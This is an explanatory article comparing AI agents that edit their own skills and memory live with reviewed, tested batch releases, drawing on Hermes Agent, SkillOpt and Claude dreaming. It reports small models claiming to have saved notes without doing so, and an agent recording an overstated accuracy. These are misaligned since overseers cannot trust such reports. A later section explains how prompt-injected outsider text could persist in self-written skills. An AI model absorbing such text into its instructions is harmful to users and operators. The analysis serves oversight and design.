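# Live self-modification versus reviewed batch releases in deployed AI agents

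## What a deployed agent can change about itself, and when the change takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the current state of a task, chooses an action such as a database query or a payment, reads the result and chooses again. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, write software and process documents. A deployed agent can improve without retraining its model, because much of its behaviour depends on text that the model reads before and during a task, and this text is easy to change. In some products the agent rewrites the text while it works, while in others a team collects proposed changes, tests them and releases them together as a new version. The choice affects how fast the agent improves and how well people can later explain why it acted as it did.

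### The parts that can change

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed after deployment. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, gives catastrophic forgetting as one reason. A model that trains on new data tends to get worse at things it could do before, and researchers have no general cure. Many companies also rent their model from a laboratory and have no access to the weights, and the same weights may serve thousands of other customers. No one can simply read what the weights contain, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, call this kind of knowledge static and opaque.

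An agent's scaffold is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour: prompts, tools, skills, memory and control code. All of it can change without training. Chase divides the scaffold into a harness, the code and instructions that every copy of the agent shares, and a context, which configures the agent for a particular user, team or organisation. An edit to the harness therefore affects every user, while an edit to the context may affect only one. According to Chase, context learning is more common at the user or organisation level than at the level of the whole agent.

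A skill is a stored procedure, usually a text file named SKILL.md with optional scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Zhou and colleagues represent it as a triple (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R the attached resources and C the conditions for loading it. Most of a skill's content is prose. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and found workflow instructions in 98.2% of them, but scripts in only 14.6% and a step for verifying the result in only 35.2%. A faulty sentence in a skill raises no error when the file loads, so someone has to run the agent or read the text to find it.

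The other main store is memory, a collection of notes that an agent reads and writes across sessions. Memory overlaps with skills, since a note about how to call a tool could be stored in either.

### One edit, in five steps

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent whose refund skill contains an instruction to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The payment provider then starts to require a reason code as well, and rejects every call without one. The skill was written correctly but is now out of date. Huang and colleagues classify edits made in response to such changes as adaptive maintenance. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term schema drift for the underlying problem, in which stored patterns of tool use become invalid when an interface changes.

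In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) checked 11 changelog items from Notion and Stripe. Six changed documentation or parameters, three added or merged neighbouring tools or endpoints, and two were larger restructurings. This was a sanity check on a few cases, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. In their experiment, they made milder changes than the shop's. They renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools, but didn't alter what any tool does. In a set of 300 tasks, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B then failed 22 that it had previously got right. In a set of 200 that they disturbed more heavily, it failed 45. The added tools caused most of the failures. When a checker returned the exact error and let the model try again, it recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the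 45.

An agent can often work around a changed tool immediately, but the fix lasts for one call, and the next conversation can begin with the same mistake. Preventing that requires editing the stored text, and the edit goes through up to five steps.

The system first captures evidence by saving a trace, the full record of one task's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and result. At the shop, the trace holds the rejected call, the error message and the successful second attempt.

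A model then writes the edit, perhaps adding a single line about the reason code. A self-edit is a change that an agent writes to its own or another agent's skills, instructions or memory. The writer can be the agent that served the customer or a separate one that reads the traces later.

The operator may then require a check. An acceptance test automatically decides whether a proposed edit stays. A demanding version runs the agent on held-out tasks, which the team keeps aside for testing and never uses to write the edit. An approval gate holds the edit until a person accepts or rejects it. Checks vary widely. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five skill-editing methods with the model fixed and an update after each task. SkillX, Trace2Skill and SkillGrad save an edit if it is well formed and changes the text. SkillOpt and SkillBoost save it only if the agent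 scores higher with it on a set of validation cases, and SkillBoost also limits how much worse any single case may get.

In the fourth step, the edit takes effect and the agent starts working from the new text. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) regards the line between candidate and admitted edits as the most important boundary in the process. Models easily produce plausible edits, so a library of skills improves only if something filters them.

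Finally, someone may roll back the edit by putting an earlier version of the text back into service. This requires stored versions, and knowing which edit to undo requires a record of why each one was made. Li points out that ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but omits the trace or test that justified the change. Some products keep part of that record. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that ties each memory to the agent and session it came from, and an option to restore an earlier version.

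An agent can put a change into use before checking it. PSN, one of the systems in Li's survey, lets a restructured skill take effect on trial and reverts it if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

### Two designs

In live self-modification, an agent's edits to itself take effect while it is in service, without a release step. The agent records evidence from its current task, writes the edit, submits it to whatever check the operator has turned on, and continues with the new text.

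In batched learning, evidence from many tasks leads to a set of proposed edits that take effect together. When a team also reviews the edits, it usually puts them in a release, a fixed, numbered version of the agent's editable text that is deployed as a whole.

Slightly simplified, the notation of Lin and colleagues makes the difference exact. Let m be the editable text, z a trace and U the rule that turns traces into edits. If the agent updates itself after every task, then

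mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, zₜ).

In the batched design, m stays the same for n tasks, so all n traces in a batch come from the same text, whereas under live self-modification each trace may come from a different one. After the n tasks, the rule produces a candidate c = U(m, z₁, …, zₙ), which may replace m. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds a pipeline of this kind, modeled on software release engineering. Each round produces exactly one release candidate, which may alter prompts, code or tool wrappers. If the candidate passes the gate, it becomes the next official version; otherwise the old version stays.

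The distinction between live and batch updates predates agents. In machine learning, an online learner adjusts its parameters as each example arrives, while a batch learner computes one adjustment from many examples. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* closely adapts the batch method to text, keeping the model frozen and editing a skill file instead of the parameters. The agent runs a batch of tasks, a second model proposes edits based on the results, and a "textual learning rate" limits how much can change in one step. The new file replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher on held-out tasks.

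### When the agent writes an edit, and what it must pass

In their older sense, "online" and "batch" describe how a learner computes an update, not who may put it into service. The word "offline" tends to blur this distinction. Chase uses it for a job that goes over recent traces after the fact, as opposed to an update "in the hot path" while the agent works. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) likewise describes adaptation during a task as online and separates it from learning between tasks. Both usages concern timing, so an "offline" update may still reach customers without anyone having reviewed it.

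It is better to ask separately when the agent writes an edit and what must happen before the edit takes effect, since existing systems pair the answers in different ways. Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation says its Hermes Agent can modify or delete any skill, and needs approval only if the user has switched on that requirement. Nous Research's *Authoring Hermes-Agent Skills (in-repo)* explains that a skill can also go into the product's code repository and ship with the package. *SkillPyramid* (2026) tries a new skill on the current task and discards it if it fails. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled job that reviews past sessions and reorganises memory. Developers choose whether its output takes effect automatically or waits for review. OpenClaw's *Dreaming (experimental)* describes a job of the same name in the OpenClaw personal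 agent, which scores notes and promotes those that qualify into long-term memory.

| When the agent writes the edit | Takes effect with no test or approval | After an automatic test | After a person's approval | With a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Hermes Agent, gate off | SkillPyramid | Hermes Agent, gate on | Hermes Agent, skill written into the repository |
| Just after the task | Trace2Skill, run task by task | SkillOpt, run task by task | Hermes Agent, skill made on request from a finished conversation, gate on | Hermes Agent, same repository route |
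| In a batch | Claude's dreaming, automatic setting | SkillOpt, run on batches; OpenClaw's dreaming | Claude's dreaming, review setting | AgentDevel |

SkillOpt appears in two rows of the table because Microsoft gave it tasks in batches, while Lin and colleagues gave it one task at a time. In both cases, an edit had to outperform the existing text on a test. The timing of an edit evidently does not determine how strictly it is checked.

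The bottom-left cell is the most likely to mislead. It covers batch jobs that are offline in Chase's sense but whose output goes live without anybody reading it. Hermes Agent with its gate on is the opposite case, since it writes the edit during a task and then has to wait for a person. The automatic tests also differ in rigor. OpenClaw's score depends partly on how often the agent recalled a note and how relevant the note was to the search, and a wrong note can do well on both.

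### The refund agent's first day and first week

The opposite corners of the table differ most. In one corner, the agent modifies itself live with no gate. On Monday the first customer waits while the agent fails, reads the error and works out that it needs a reason code. The agent adds a line to the refund skill, and later customers get their money on the first attempt. But if the agent got its call through by entering "other" as the reason, and saved that as the rule, every refund for the rest of the day carries a useless code and no error appears. By Friday the agent may have reworded the skill several more times.

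Now suppose the shop ships reviewed releases once a week. The skill stays wrong from Monday until Friday's release. Each refund begins with a rejected call, and the agent then has to find the missing field again or hand the customer to a human colleague. Even a successful recovery takes time. In one run by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a repair call took 13.0 seconds on average. By midweek, the traces show the same failure in many conversations, along with the codes the provider accepted for different kinds of return. A batch job proposes a one-line fix, the team tests it on held-out refund cases, someone who knows the payment system reads it, and on Friday every copy of the agent receives the new version.

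Huang and colleagues found that 83.1% of successive changes to the same skill came within a week of each other, but they studied only skills with more than three recorded changes, which leaves out the ones that people write and then forget.

Live self-modification and reviewed batch releases differ most visibly in speed, but they also differ in reviewability, reproducibility and accountability. Reviewability is how well a person can read a change together with the evidence for it and judge whether to accept it. Reproducibility is the ability to reconstruct the exact text, model and tools an agent had during a past task and rerun the task under the same conditions. Accountability means that someone can trace an agent's action to the edit that led to it, and that edit to a person or organisation that must answer for the result.

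## How an agent edits its own skills in service

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from Nous Research that people run on their own machines and talk to in a terminal or through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. By default, it writes skills, rewrites them later and works from the new text without asking anyone. Nous Research documents the process in enough detail to trace an edit from the error that prompts it to the later tasks it affects.

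### What prompts a save

Hermes relies on the model itself, rather than a separate program, to detect lessons. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, includes a request to save any non-trivial workflow for reuse. In practice, according to Nous Research, the agent saves a skill when it has worked out a procedure of several steps, found a way past errors, or been corrected by the user. The refund agent's Monday morning is an example of finding a way past errors. An outside description, *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, adds that the agent first decides that it has completed the task successfully. The same model therefore does the work, judges the result and chooses whether to keep the method.

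In a small test by the tutorial site CodeCut, described in *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, Hermes ran on the open model qwen3-coder:30b and had to debug a machine-learning script that crashed on messy data. Hermes fixed the script in 14 tool calls and then saved a skill called data-cleaning-for-machine-learning, although the prompt never mentioned skills. It reported an accuracy of 1.0, but the script CodeCut supplied scores its model on the same rows used to train it, so Hermes saved its method with only weak evidence that it had cleaned the data well.

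*Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's guide to the agent's notes, warns that models with fewer than roughly 30 billion parameters often reply that they have saved something without calling the tool that saves it.

### The skill tool

The agent changes its skills with a tool called skill_manage. The "create" action writes a new SKILL.md file. The "patch" action normally replaces an old string with a new one, both supplied by the agent, but it can also replace the whole file. The "delete" action removes a skill, and two other actions add and remove supporting files such as scripts. Nous Research prefers small patches because the agent only has to output the text that changes.

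The company also says a skill should contain the steps in order, the commands that work and the pitfalls that waste time. Each pitfall should be a general rule with one clause explaining why it holds. The file should leave out dates, issue numbers, quoted chat and the story of what went wrong. A linter, a program that checks the form of a text, runs on each new skill and on patches to the main file. It warns about text dense with issue numbers, a skill with more than 60 reference files or a main file longer than about 24,000 characters. It never blocks a write, and none of these warnings concerns whether the instruction is right.

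### The review after a turn

Hermes also uses the same tool in a background review. About every ten turns, after the agent has answered the user, a copy of the agent rereads the conversation and saves whatever seems worth keeping. Earlier versions instead added a reminder to the user's messages, telling the agent to save things. These reminders had appeared in 43% of user messages across 15 sessions when teknium1 (2026) replaced them in a change to the Hermes code. In some confirmed cases, the agent had made tool calls in response to the reminder before starting on the user's request.

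By default, the review uses the same model as the conversation. It can read files, write memory and manage skills, but it has no other tools unless the operator adds them by name. The refund agent's review can therefore write a new rule about the refund tool but can't call the tool to test the rule, so it bases the rule only on what the conversation contains.

The review can use a meaningful share of all tokens on a busy machine, so Nous Research limits the text it can reread to 75% of the model's context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once), up to 600,000 tokens. An operator can also turn the review off or give it to a cheaper model. In the company's benchmarks, the cheaper model cut the cost by a factor of three to five and saved the same memories and nearly the same skills. The benchmarks did not measure whether the saved text helped anyone.

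The user normally sees a short line in the chat, such as a notice that the agent has patched a certain skill. Turning the notice off doesn't stop the agent from changing its skills.

The review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those a person wrote by hand. Narrower rules apply to deletion and to the curator, a maintenance job that archives unused skills. The table follows the rules in Nous Research's *Curator*.

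| Kind of skill | Can the review rewrite it? | Can the review archive it? | Can the curator archive it for lack of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Yes | No | Only if the user hands it over |
| Shipped with Hermes | Yes | No | Only if the user opts in |
| Installed from the online skills hub | Yes | No | No |
| Created by the agent during a conversation | Yes | No | Only if the user hands it over |
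| Created by the background review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pinned by the user | Yes | No | No |

Pinning thus keeps a skill from being removed but not from being rewritten. Once the review has edited a bundled or installed skill, Hermes also treats it as locally modified and stops overwriting it with updates. If the shop had installed its refund skill from the payment provider, a one-line edit by the background review would block the provider's later corrections until somebody forced an update.

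### One patch and the tasks it reaches

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on Hermes, and the agent gets Monday's first refund through with the reason code "other". A plausible patch would look like this, with a minus sign before the line it removes and a plus sign before the lines it adds:

```diff
 ## Procedure
 1. Look up the order and check that it qualifies for a refund.
-2. Call issue_refund with order_id and amount.
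+2. Call issue_refund with order_id, amount and reason_code. The payment
+   provider rejects calls without a reason code. It accepts "other".
```

Every sentence in the patch is true. The trouble is that a model reading it later will probably take the last one as advice.

The new text reaches other tasks through an index. According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, the system prompt lists the available skills with a short description of each, along with an instruction to load and follow any skill that clearly matches the task. The agent reads the full file only when it loads the skill, and the text then stays in that conversation.

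Suppose the agent saves the patch to its refund skill at 9:10. If a customer began a refund at 9:00, the agent may have already loaded the old version, in which case the refund still fails once and needs the workaround. A customer who arrives at 9:15 with a broken kettle gets the new version. That refund succeeds on the first attempt, but the agent files it under "other" even though the provider has a code for damaged goods. A customer asking about a delivery date is unaffected, because the refund skill appears in that conversation only as a line in the index. A scheduled job that processes the day's remaining refunds overnight loads the new version with nobody watching. The shop's exchange skill has its own instruction to call the refund tool, so it keeps the old step and continues to fail.

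If the shop runs several copies of the agent, each with its own skills folder, a patch made by one copy never reaches the others. But Hermes edits an existing skill wherever it finds it, so if several copies read the same writable folder, a patch made during one customer's conversation changes the instructions for all of them.

A new skill can reach running conversations because Hermes compares the index at every turn and attaches a note when a skill has appeared or disappeared. This patch doesn't change the index, so running conversations get no such note. Hermes saves a new memory to disk immediately, but the model normally doesn't see it until the next session.

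### The approval setting

All of this happens without human approval because the setting skills.write_approval is false by default. When the user sets it to true, Hermes stages every skill write, from either the conversation or the background review, in a separate folder and keeps working from the old text. A person can then list the pending changes with one-line summaries, open the full diffs, and approve or reject them. Staged changes survive a restart.

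Nous Research suggests the setting for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for people who want to watch the process. It also recommends the equivalent setting for memory to users who complain that the agent saved a wrong assumption about them. Memory has some protection even without this setting, because the background review always stages a change when it edits or removes an existing entry.

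How much the approval gate catches depends on whether the reviewer reads the full diff. In a chat app, Hermes shortens the diff, and the reviewer can approve from the summary alone or approve everything at once. A colleague who knows the payment codes would probably question the wording about "other" in the shop's patch, but a summary such as "add reason code to refund call" would give them no reason to open the full diff.

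Nous Research keeps a copy of the prompt and tool descriptions that a fresh installation sends to the model, and an automatic test fails if a programmer changes them without updating the copy. The updated copy shows reviewers the exact wording that changed, and the core team must approve the change before it goes in. Skills that the agent writes on a user's machine do not go through this process.

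### The curator and the two ways to undo an edit

An agent that saves a file whenever it solves a new problem soon has dozens of narrow, nearly duplicate files. Nous Research built the curator to limit this buildup. The curator runs when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours.

Pruning, the part of the curator that is on by default, doesn't use a model. It marks unused skills as stale and later moves them to an archive folder, from which the user can restore them. The documentation gives defaults of 14 days for stale and 30 for archived, although an older passage on the same page still lists 30 and 90, the values CodeCut found in its own installation. Pruning skips pinned skills and any skill that a scheduled job refers to. It also skips skills that the background review didn't create, unless the user hands them over. In a sample status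 report from Nous Research, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 others unmanaged.

In the other part, which is off by default, a model reads the skills, patches some and merges overlapping ones into broader "umbrella" skills. Nous Research leaves it off because every run costs money, with a full sweep typically taking 50 to 100 model calls, and because it restructures the library so broadly. CodeCut tried it as a dry run, which lists the proposed changes without making them. It first added three deliberately overlapping skills about cleaning messy CSV files, and the curator proposed merging all three into the data-cleaning skill from the debugging test. The deliberate overlap made this an easy case.

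Before a merging run, Hermes saves a snapshot of the whole active skills folder, which the user can restore with one command. It takes no snapshot before the default pruning, because pruning only moves folders that the user can move back.

For undoing single edits, Hermes keeps a ledger that records each change to a skill, whether from an ordinary conversation or the curator, along with the affected files before and after. A user can pick an entry and restore its files to how they were before that change. Because this restores whole files, undoing Monday's refund patch on Friday would also discard anything the agent had added to the same file since. If Hermes fails to write the ledger entry, the edit still goes through but can't be undone this way. With either form of undo, refunds already filed under "other" stay there until someone corrects them by hand.

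### A variant that tests the edit

Hermes's default loop does not run an edited skill before keeping it. *Memento-Skills* (2026), by Zhou, Guo, Liu and colleagues, describes a research system that does. Like Hermes, the system keeps the model fixed and edits skills as it moves between tasks.

After each task, a model acting as judge compares the agent's answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, another model call reads the trace and the judge's reasons and picks the one skill most responsible for the failure. A rewriter then changes that skill's files, for instance by adding a safeguard or a different strategy. The system also tracks how often each skill succeeds:

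U = successes / (successes + failures).

If U falls below a threshold after a minimum number of uses, the system stops patching the skill and either redesigns it or writes a new one.

The system then makes up a test case, runs the updated skill on it and has the judge score the result. If the skill fails, the system rolls back the edit. The agent also retries the original task with the updated skill, up to a fixed number of rounds.

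The team tested this system with Gemini-3.1-Flash on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. They compared it with a version that retrieves skills and collects feedback but never edits the skills.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for learning | 100 | 788 |
| Separate test questions | 65 | 342 |
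| Test score without skill editing | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score with skill editing | 66.0% | 38.7% |
| Skills at the start | 5 | 5 |
| Skills after learning | 41 | 235 |

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is more convincing than the one on GAIA. Its questions fall into subjects, and the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another. On GAIA, the agent never used most of the improved skills during the test, because no test question was similar enough. The gain there was about nine questions, and it is unclear how much of it came from the edits. A refund desk should be more like Humanity's Last Exam, because the same few problems recur all day.

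The shop is worse off in another respect because its refund desk has no answer key, whereas the judge in *Memento-Skills* has the correct answer to every question it learns from. A made-up test for the shop's patch would most likely check that the refund goes through, and it does with "other". The comparison also switched off all skill editing at once, so it doesn't show how much the test and rollback contribute on their own. *Memento-Skills* leaves open, for future work, whether a skill does its job without breaking something else.

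*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) likewise evaluates skills before the agent reuses them. Its strongest evidence comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. These tests help only when a skill contains code, and most of the public skills Huang and colleagues examined have no scripts.

### Where the loop breaks

The refund patch goes wrong because it turns one episode into a rule. The background review has only one conversation to work from, in which a customer's refund went through with "other". Nous Research's style rules add to the problem by having skills leave out the date and the story. This makes a skill shorter and easier to reuse, but later readers, human or model, can't tell that the rule rests on a single case. And because the wrong code produces no error, the agent has no obvious reason to recheck the rule.

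The curator wouldn't remove it either, because it prunes skills that go unused and keeps a faulty one that the agent loads every day. As the library grows, the agent also has to choose among more entries with similar descriptions. *Memento-Skills* tested this kind of choice with 140 synthetic requests and skills from public repositories. Keyword search ranked the right skill first for 32% of the requests, compared with 54% for a general-purpose language-similarity model and 60% for a model trained for the task. These rates don't carry over directly to Hermes, whose main model reads the index and chooses. But if two of the shop's skills describe refunds, the agent may correct one and later load the other.

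Later edits also build on earlier mistakes. Zhou and colleagues point out that errors spread from one stage of a skill's life to the next, since an incomplete skill is harder to find and a poor match retrieves the wrong procedure. In the shop, a customer might ask on Wednesday why the receipt gives the reason as "other". The agent explains, and the review adds an instruction to inform customers that the shop files returns this way. That line accurately describes what the agent has been doing since Monday, which makes the original mistake look like policy. If the curator then merges the refund and exchange skills, it may copy both lines into the new file. Nous Research warns of a similar effect in memory when two agents share one home directory, because each builds on the other's entries until the notes contain things that neither agent nor the user wrote.

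Self-editing is riskier when an agent reads text from outsiders, such as emails, web pages and customer messages. A model sometimes follows instructions it finds in such text, a weakness known as prompt injection. Without self-editing, the effect on the agent's instructions normally ends with the conversation. A live loop can write the outsider's text into a skill, which the agent then loads as instructions in later conversations. Hermes also treats a correction from the user as a reason to save. That makes sense when the user owns the machine, but in a shop the user is a customer, who may be mistaken about the refund policy or have a reason to misstate it.

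Hermes scans memory entries and third-party skills for suspicious text. It has a similar scanner for skills the agent writes itself, but Nous Research leaves it off by default because it raised too many false alarms over legitimate work with passwords and keys. Even when it is on, the scanner looks for patterns such as attempts to steal credentials, so it would miss a false refund rule written in ordinary business language. With write approval on, a person could read that rule before the agent applies it to the next customer.

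## How improvements are collected, tested and released in batches

A complete pipeline for batched learning selects traces, finds recurring failures, writes candidate edits and tests them on held-out tasks. Edits that pass stay inactive while a reviewer checks them. The pipeline then releases them together and monitors the results. Existing tools rarely cover all of these steps. Some test every edit but make review optional, while others rely on careful review and run no tests.

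### Choosing traces and finding what recurs

By Thursday, the online shop has several hundred conversations in which the first refund call failed. Only the conversations that a pipeline processes can lead to improvements. *Build a self-improving agent*, a guide from Warp, which sells tools for running coding agents, describes how to select cases where a person corrected the agent. Its example is a triage agent, which reads new bug reports and labels them. Once a week, a script gathers the cases where a maintainer changed the agent's label, reopened an issue the agent had closed or explained in a comment why the agent was wrong. Each case shows what a person thought should have happened, which an error message alone doesn't show.

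By default, SkillOpt-Sleep, a nightly tool from Microsoft, reads the last 72 hours of a user's sessions and extracts up to 40 tasks. With Anthropic's dreams feature, the developer specifies which sessions to use, up to 100 at a time.

The pipeline then has to separate general lessons from one-off events. Raw traces mix useful steps with irrelevant and failed ones, so reliable improvement depends on patterns that hold across several traces, according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). Microsoft's SkillOpt gives its editing model eight traces at a time, with failures and successes in separate groups. The instructions tell the model to look for failures that the traces have in common and forbid rules containing values from a single task. The successes help the model preserve behavior that already works.

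Reading eight of the shop's traces together would show that the provider has accepted the codes "damaged", "wrong size" and "other", which suggests that the code should depend on the customer's reason for the return.

### The SkillOpt algorithm

In SkillOpt, the target model carries out the tasks and the optimizer model edits the skill file, though one model can fill both roles. Microsoft split each benchmark into training, selection and test tasks. Training tasks supply the traces, results on the selection tasks determine whether an edit stays, and test tasks are used only for the final score. For SearchQA, a set of questions with search results attached, Microsoft used 400 training, 200 selection and 1,400 test tasks.

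With the default settings, one round works like this:

1. The target model carries out 40 training tasks with the current skill, and a scorer marks each result.
2. The optimizer reads the traces in groups and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The optimizer merges the proposals and drops duplicates. If a correction of a failure conflicts with advice drawn from a success, the correction normally wins.
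4. The optimizer ranks what remains and keeps at most four edits. This cap is the textual learning rate, and it shrinks to two by the end of the run.
5. The target model carries out the selection tasks with the edited skill.

The comparison in step 5 is the gate. Let m be the current skill, c the edited one, x₁ to x_N the selection tasks and r(m, x) the score, from 0 to 1, that the agent gets on task x with skill m. The average is

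S(m) = [r(m, x₁) + … + r(m, x_N)] / N,

and SkillOpt replaces m with c only if S(c) > S(m). With 200 tasks that the scorer marks right or wrong, one extra correct answer is enough to pass, so an edit can get through by luck, or by fixing ten tasks and breaking nine. Small sets cause the opposite trouble. With ten or fewer selection tasks, according to Microsoft, the strict gate often rejects every candidate, and the project offers a version that gives partial credit.

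When an edit fails, SkillOpt stores it in a buffer with the failures it was meant to fix and the drop in score it caused. The optimizer receives the buffer in later rounds of the same pass through the training tasks. At the shop, a first candidate edit might tell the agent that the provider accepts "other". If the scorer checks for the right code, the score falls. The buffer then shows that the missing code is still a problem and that this fix lowered the score, so the optimizer may propose matching the code to the customer's reason instead.

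Most rounds do not lead to an accepted update. On SearchQA, the 400 training tasks are split into rounds of 40, so each pass takes ten rounds and the default four passes take forty. About four of those forty rounds led to an accepted update.

From the second pass on, SkillOpt runs 20 training tasks with both the previous pass's skill and the current one, because a single round can't show whether the skill is slowly getting worse at something it used to do well. The optimizer sorts the tasks into those that improved, got worse, failed both times or succeeded both times, then writes general guidance into a part of the skill file that ordinary edits can't change. Microsoft calls this the slow update. The optimizer also keeps notes, which the target model never sees, on the kinds of edit that tend to help.

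In the paper, the slow update has to pass the gate like any other edit, but Microsoft later changed the default. Its *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* says the program now inserts the guidance into both the current and the best skill without testing it, unless the user turns the test back on. The guide also says nobody can disable the gate for ordinary edits. A team that installs SkillOpt because it tests every change should check this setting first.

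### What SkillOpt gained

Microsoft tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven models, from GPT-5.5 down to the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. It also ran GPT-5.5 inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on five of the benchmarks. SkillOpt had the best or tied-best score in all 52 combinations. The alternatives included skills written by experts, skills a model wrote in one attempt, and other automatic methods. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPT-5.5 in plain chat.

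| Benchmark | Kind of task | No skill | Expert-written skill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Questions with search results | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Changing spreadsheets with code | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA | Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | Questions about document images | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
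| ALFWorld | Chores in a simulated household | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Average | | 58.8 | 73.7 | 82.3 |

Microsoft leads with the 23.5-point gain over no skill at all. For a company that already has a competent skill file, the average margin of 8.6 points over expert-written skills is more relevant. More than half of that margin comes from the mathematics benchmark. The experts' files were also short and, unlike SkillOpt's, were never revised in response to failures, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person could do after a week of reading traces.

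Microsoft also tried different settings on three of the benchmarks, and the headline scores for those three equal the best results from these trials on the same data split. With the default settings, SkillOpt scored 87.1 on SearchQA, 77.5 on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3 on LiveMathematicianBench, still far above the scores without a skill.

In one of these trials, the benefit of batching seems to have come from seeing many different tasks, and much less from waiting to process them together. When SkillOpt learned from a single training example, it scored 47.5 on SpreadsheetBench, not much better than with no skill. It scored 69.0 with a fifth of the training tasks and 78.0 with all of them. The number of tasks per round hardly mattered: rounds of eight tasks gave 76.8, and rounds covering the whole training set gave 75.0. An agent that edited itself often, but tested each edit against a broad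 set of tasks, might therefore get most of the same benefit.

Removing the algorithm's buffer of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Removing both the slow update and the optimizer's private notes lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5 to 55.0, but lowered scores on each of the other two benchmarks by less than two points. None of these trials removed the gate, so its effect remains unmeasured. Trace2Skill has no gate and usually scored lower than SkillOpt, but the two also differ in other ways.

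The finished skills were between 379 and 1,995 tokens long, short enough to read in a few minutes. Each came from one to four accepted updates, although a single update can contain several edits. Training took 21.4 million tokens for the spreadsheet skill and 213.8 million for the SearchQA skill. The optimizer doesn't run once the skill is in service, so the training computation is spread over more tasks as the agent keeps using the file.

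A skill is also tuned to the model that helped produce it. The spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4 raised the score of the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by 3.0 points, while a skill trained for the small model raised it by 19.0. Skills transferred better between coding agents. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex brought GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code to 81.8, slightly higher than a skill trained in Claude Code did. A team that switches to a cheaper model would do well to repeat its tests, even if the skill file stays the same.

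### Staging a proposal overnight

Most people's work doesn't come with a scorer, as a benchmark does. Microsoft's *skillopt-sleep* adapts the method for people who use an agent such as Claude Code on their own computers. Each night, or on request, the tool reads past sessions and extracts recurring requests, along with anything in the transcript that can be used to check the results. It reruns these tasks with the current skill and memory files, proposes up to four edits, and tests the edited files on tasks it has set aside.

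Edits that pass go into a staging folder with a report of the scores before and after. The agent's working files stay the same until the user gives a command to adopt the proposal. The tool then backs up the old files and copies the new ones over them. Microsoft tells the agent running the tool to show the user the scores and the exact edits before suggesting adoption.

The user can loosen most of these controls. One option adopts passing edits automatically, and another accepts every edit without a test. With both on, the nightly job would be live self-modification on a schedule. A stricter option, off by default, rejects an edit if the score drops on any held-out task. The default run calls no model. It uses a free stand-in to demonstrate the procedure, and the tool starts to learn from the user's work only after the user selects a real provider. The tool then sends parts of old transcripts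 to that provider, and Microsoft warns that some passwords or other secrets may remain in them.

Rerunning old sessions is easier for some kinds of work than others. A coding task can start again from a copy of the files. If the refund agent replayed Monday's conversations with its normal tools, it would pay the refunds a second time, so the shop needs a test version of the payment system. The test version must also enforce the new rule about reason codes, or the old skill will appear to work.

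### Dreams and separate memory stores

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, combines the two designs. Its agents write to their memory stores during a task, without waiting for a release. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up in a store over many sessions. A batch job called a dream cleans up the store.

The developer supplies one memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, chooses a model and may add general instructions. The job copies the store, then spends minutes or a few hours merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding patterns from the transcripts. It never changes the original. The developer can attach the new store to future sessions, either beside the old one or in its place, or discard it. Going back is simple as long as the developer keeps the old store.

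When entries conflict, the dream keeps the latest value. This is right for a customer's new address, but it would be wrong for the shop if Thursday's note to use "other" replaced Tuesday's note to match the code to the customer's reason. The developer can correct the entry in the new store by hand, but can't use the dream's instructions to change a particular sentence, because they only steer it in general terms. Anthropic also keeps a transcript of the dream, so a reviewer can look up what it read before it wrote a questionable note.

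Anthropic does not describe a test of the new store on held-out tasks. A developer who wants one has to build it, for example by running the same tasks with each store attached. Developers can even skip reading the new store, because dreaming also has an automatic setting.

The best-known figure about dreaming comes from Harvey, a customer that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey reported that completion rates in its own tests rose about sixfold once its agents could remember things such as workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the earlier completion rate. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the earlier rate was at most about 17%, so Harvey was evidently testing work that its agents usually failed to finish. A single remembered workaround could make a large difference on such work, but an agent that already finishes most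 of its tasks cannot improve sixfold.

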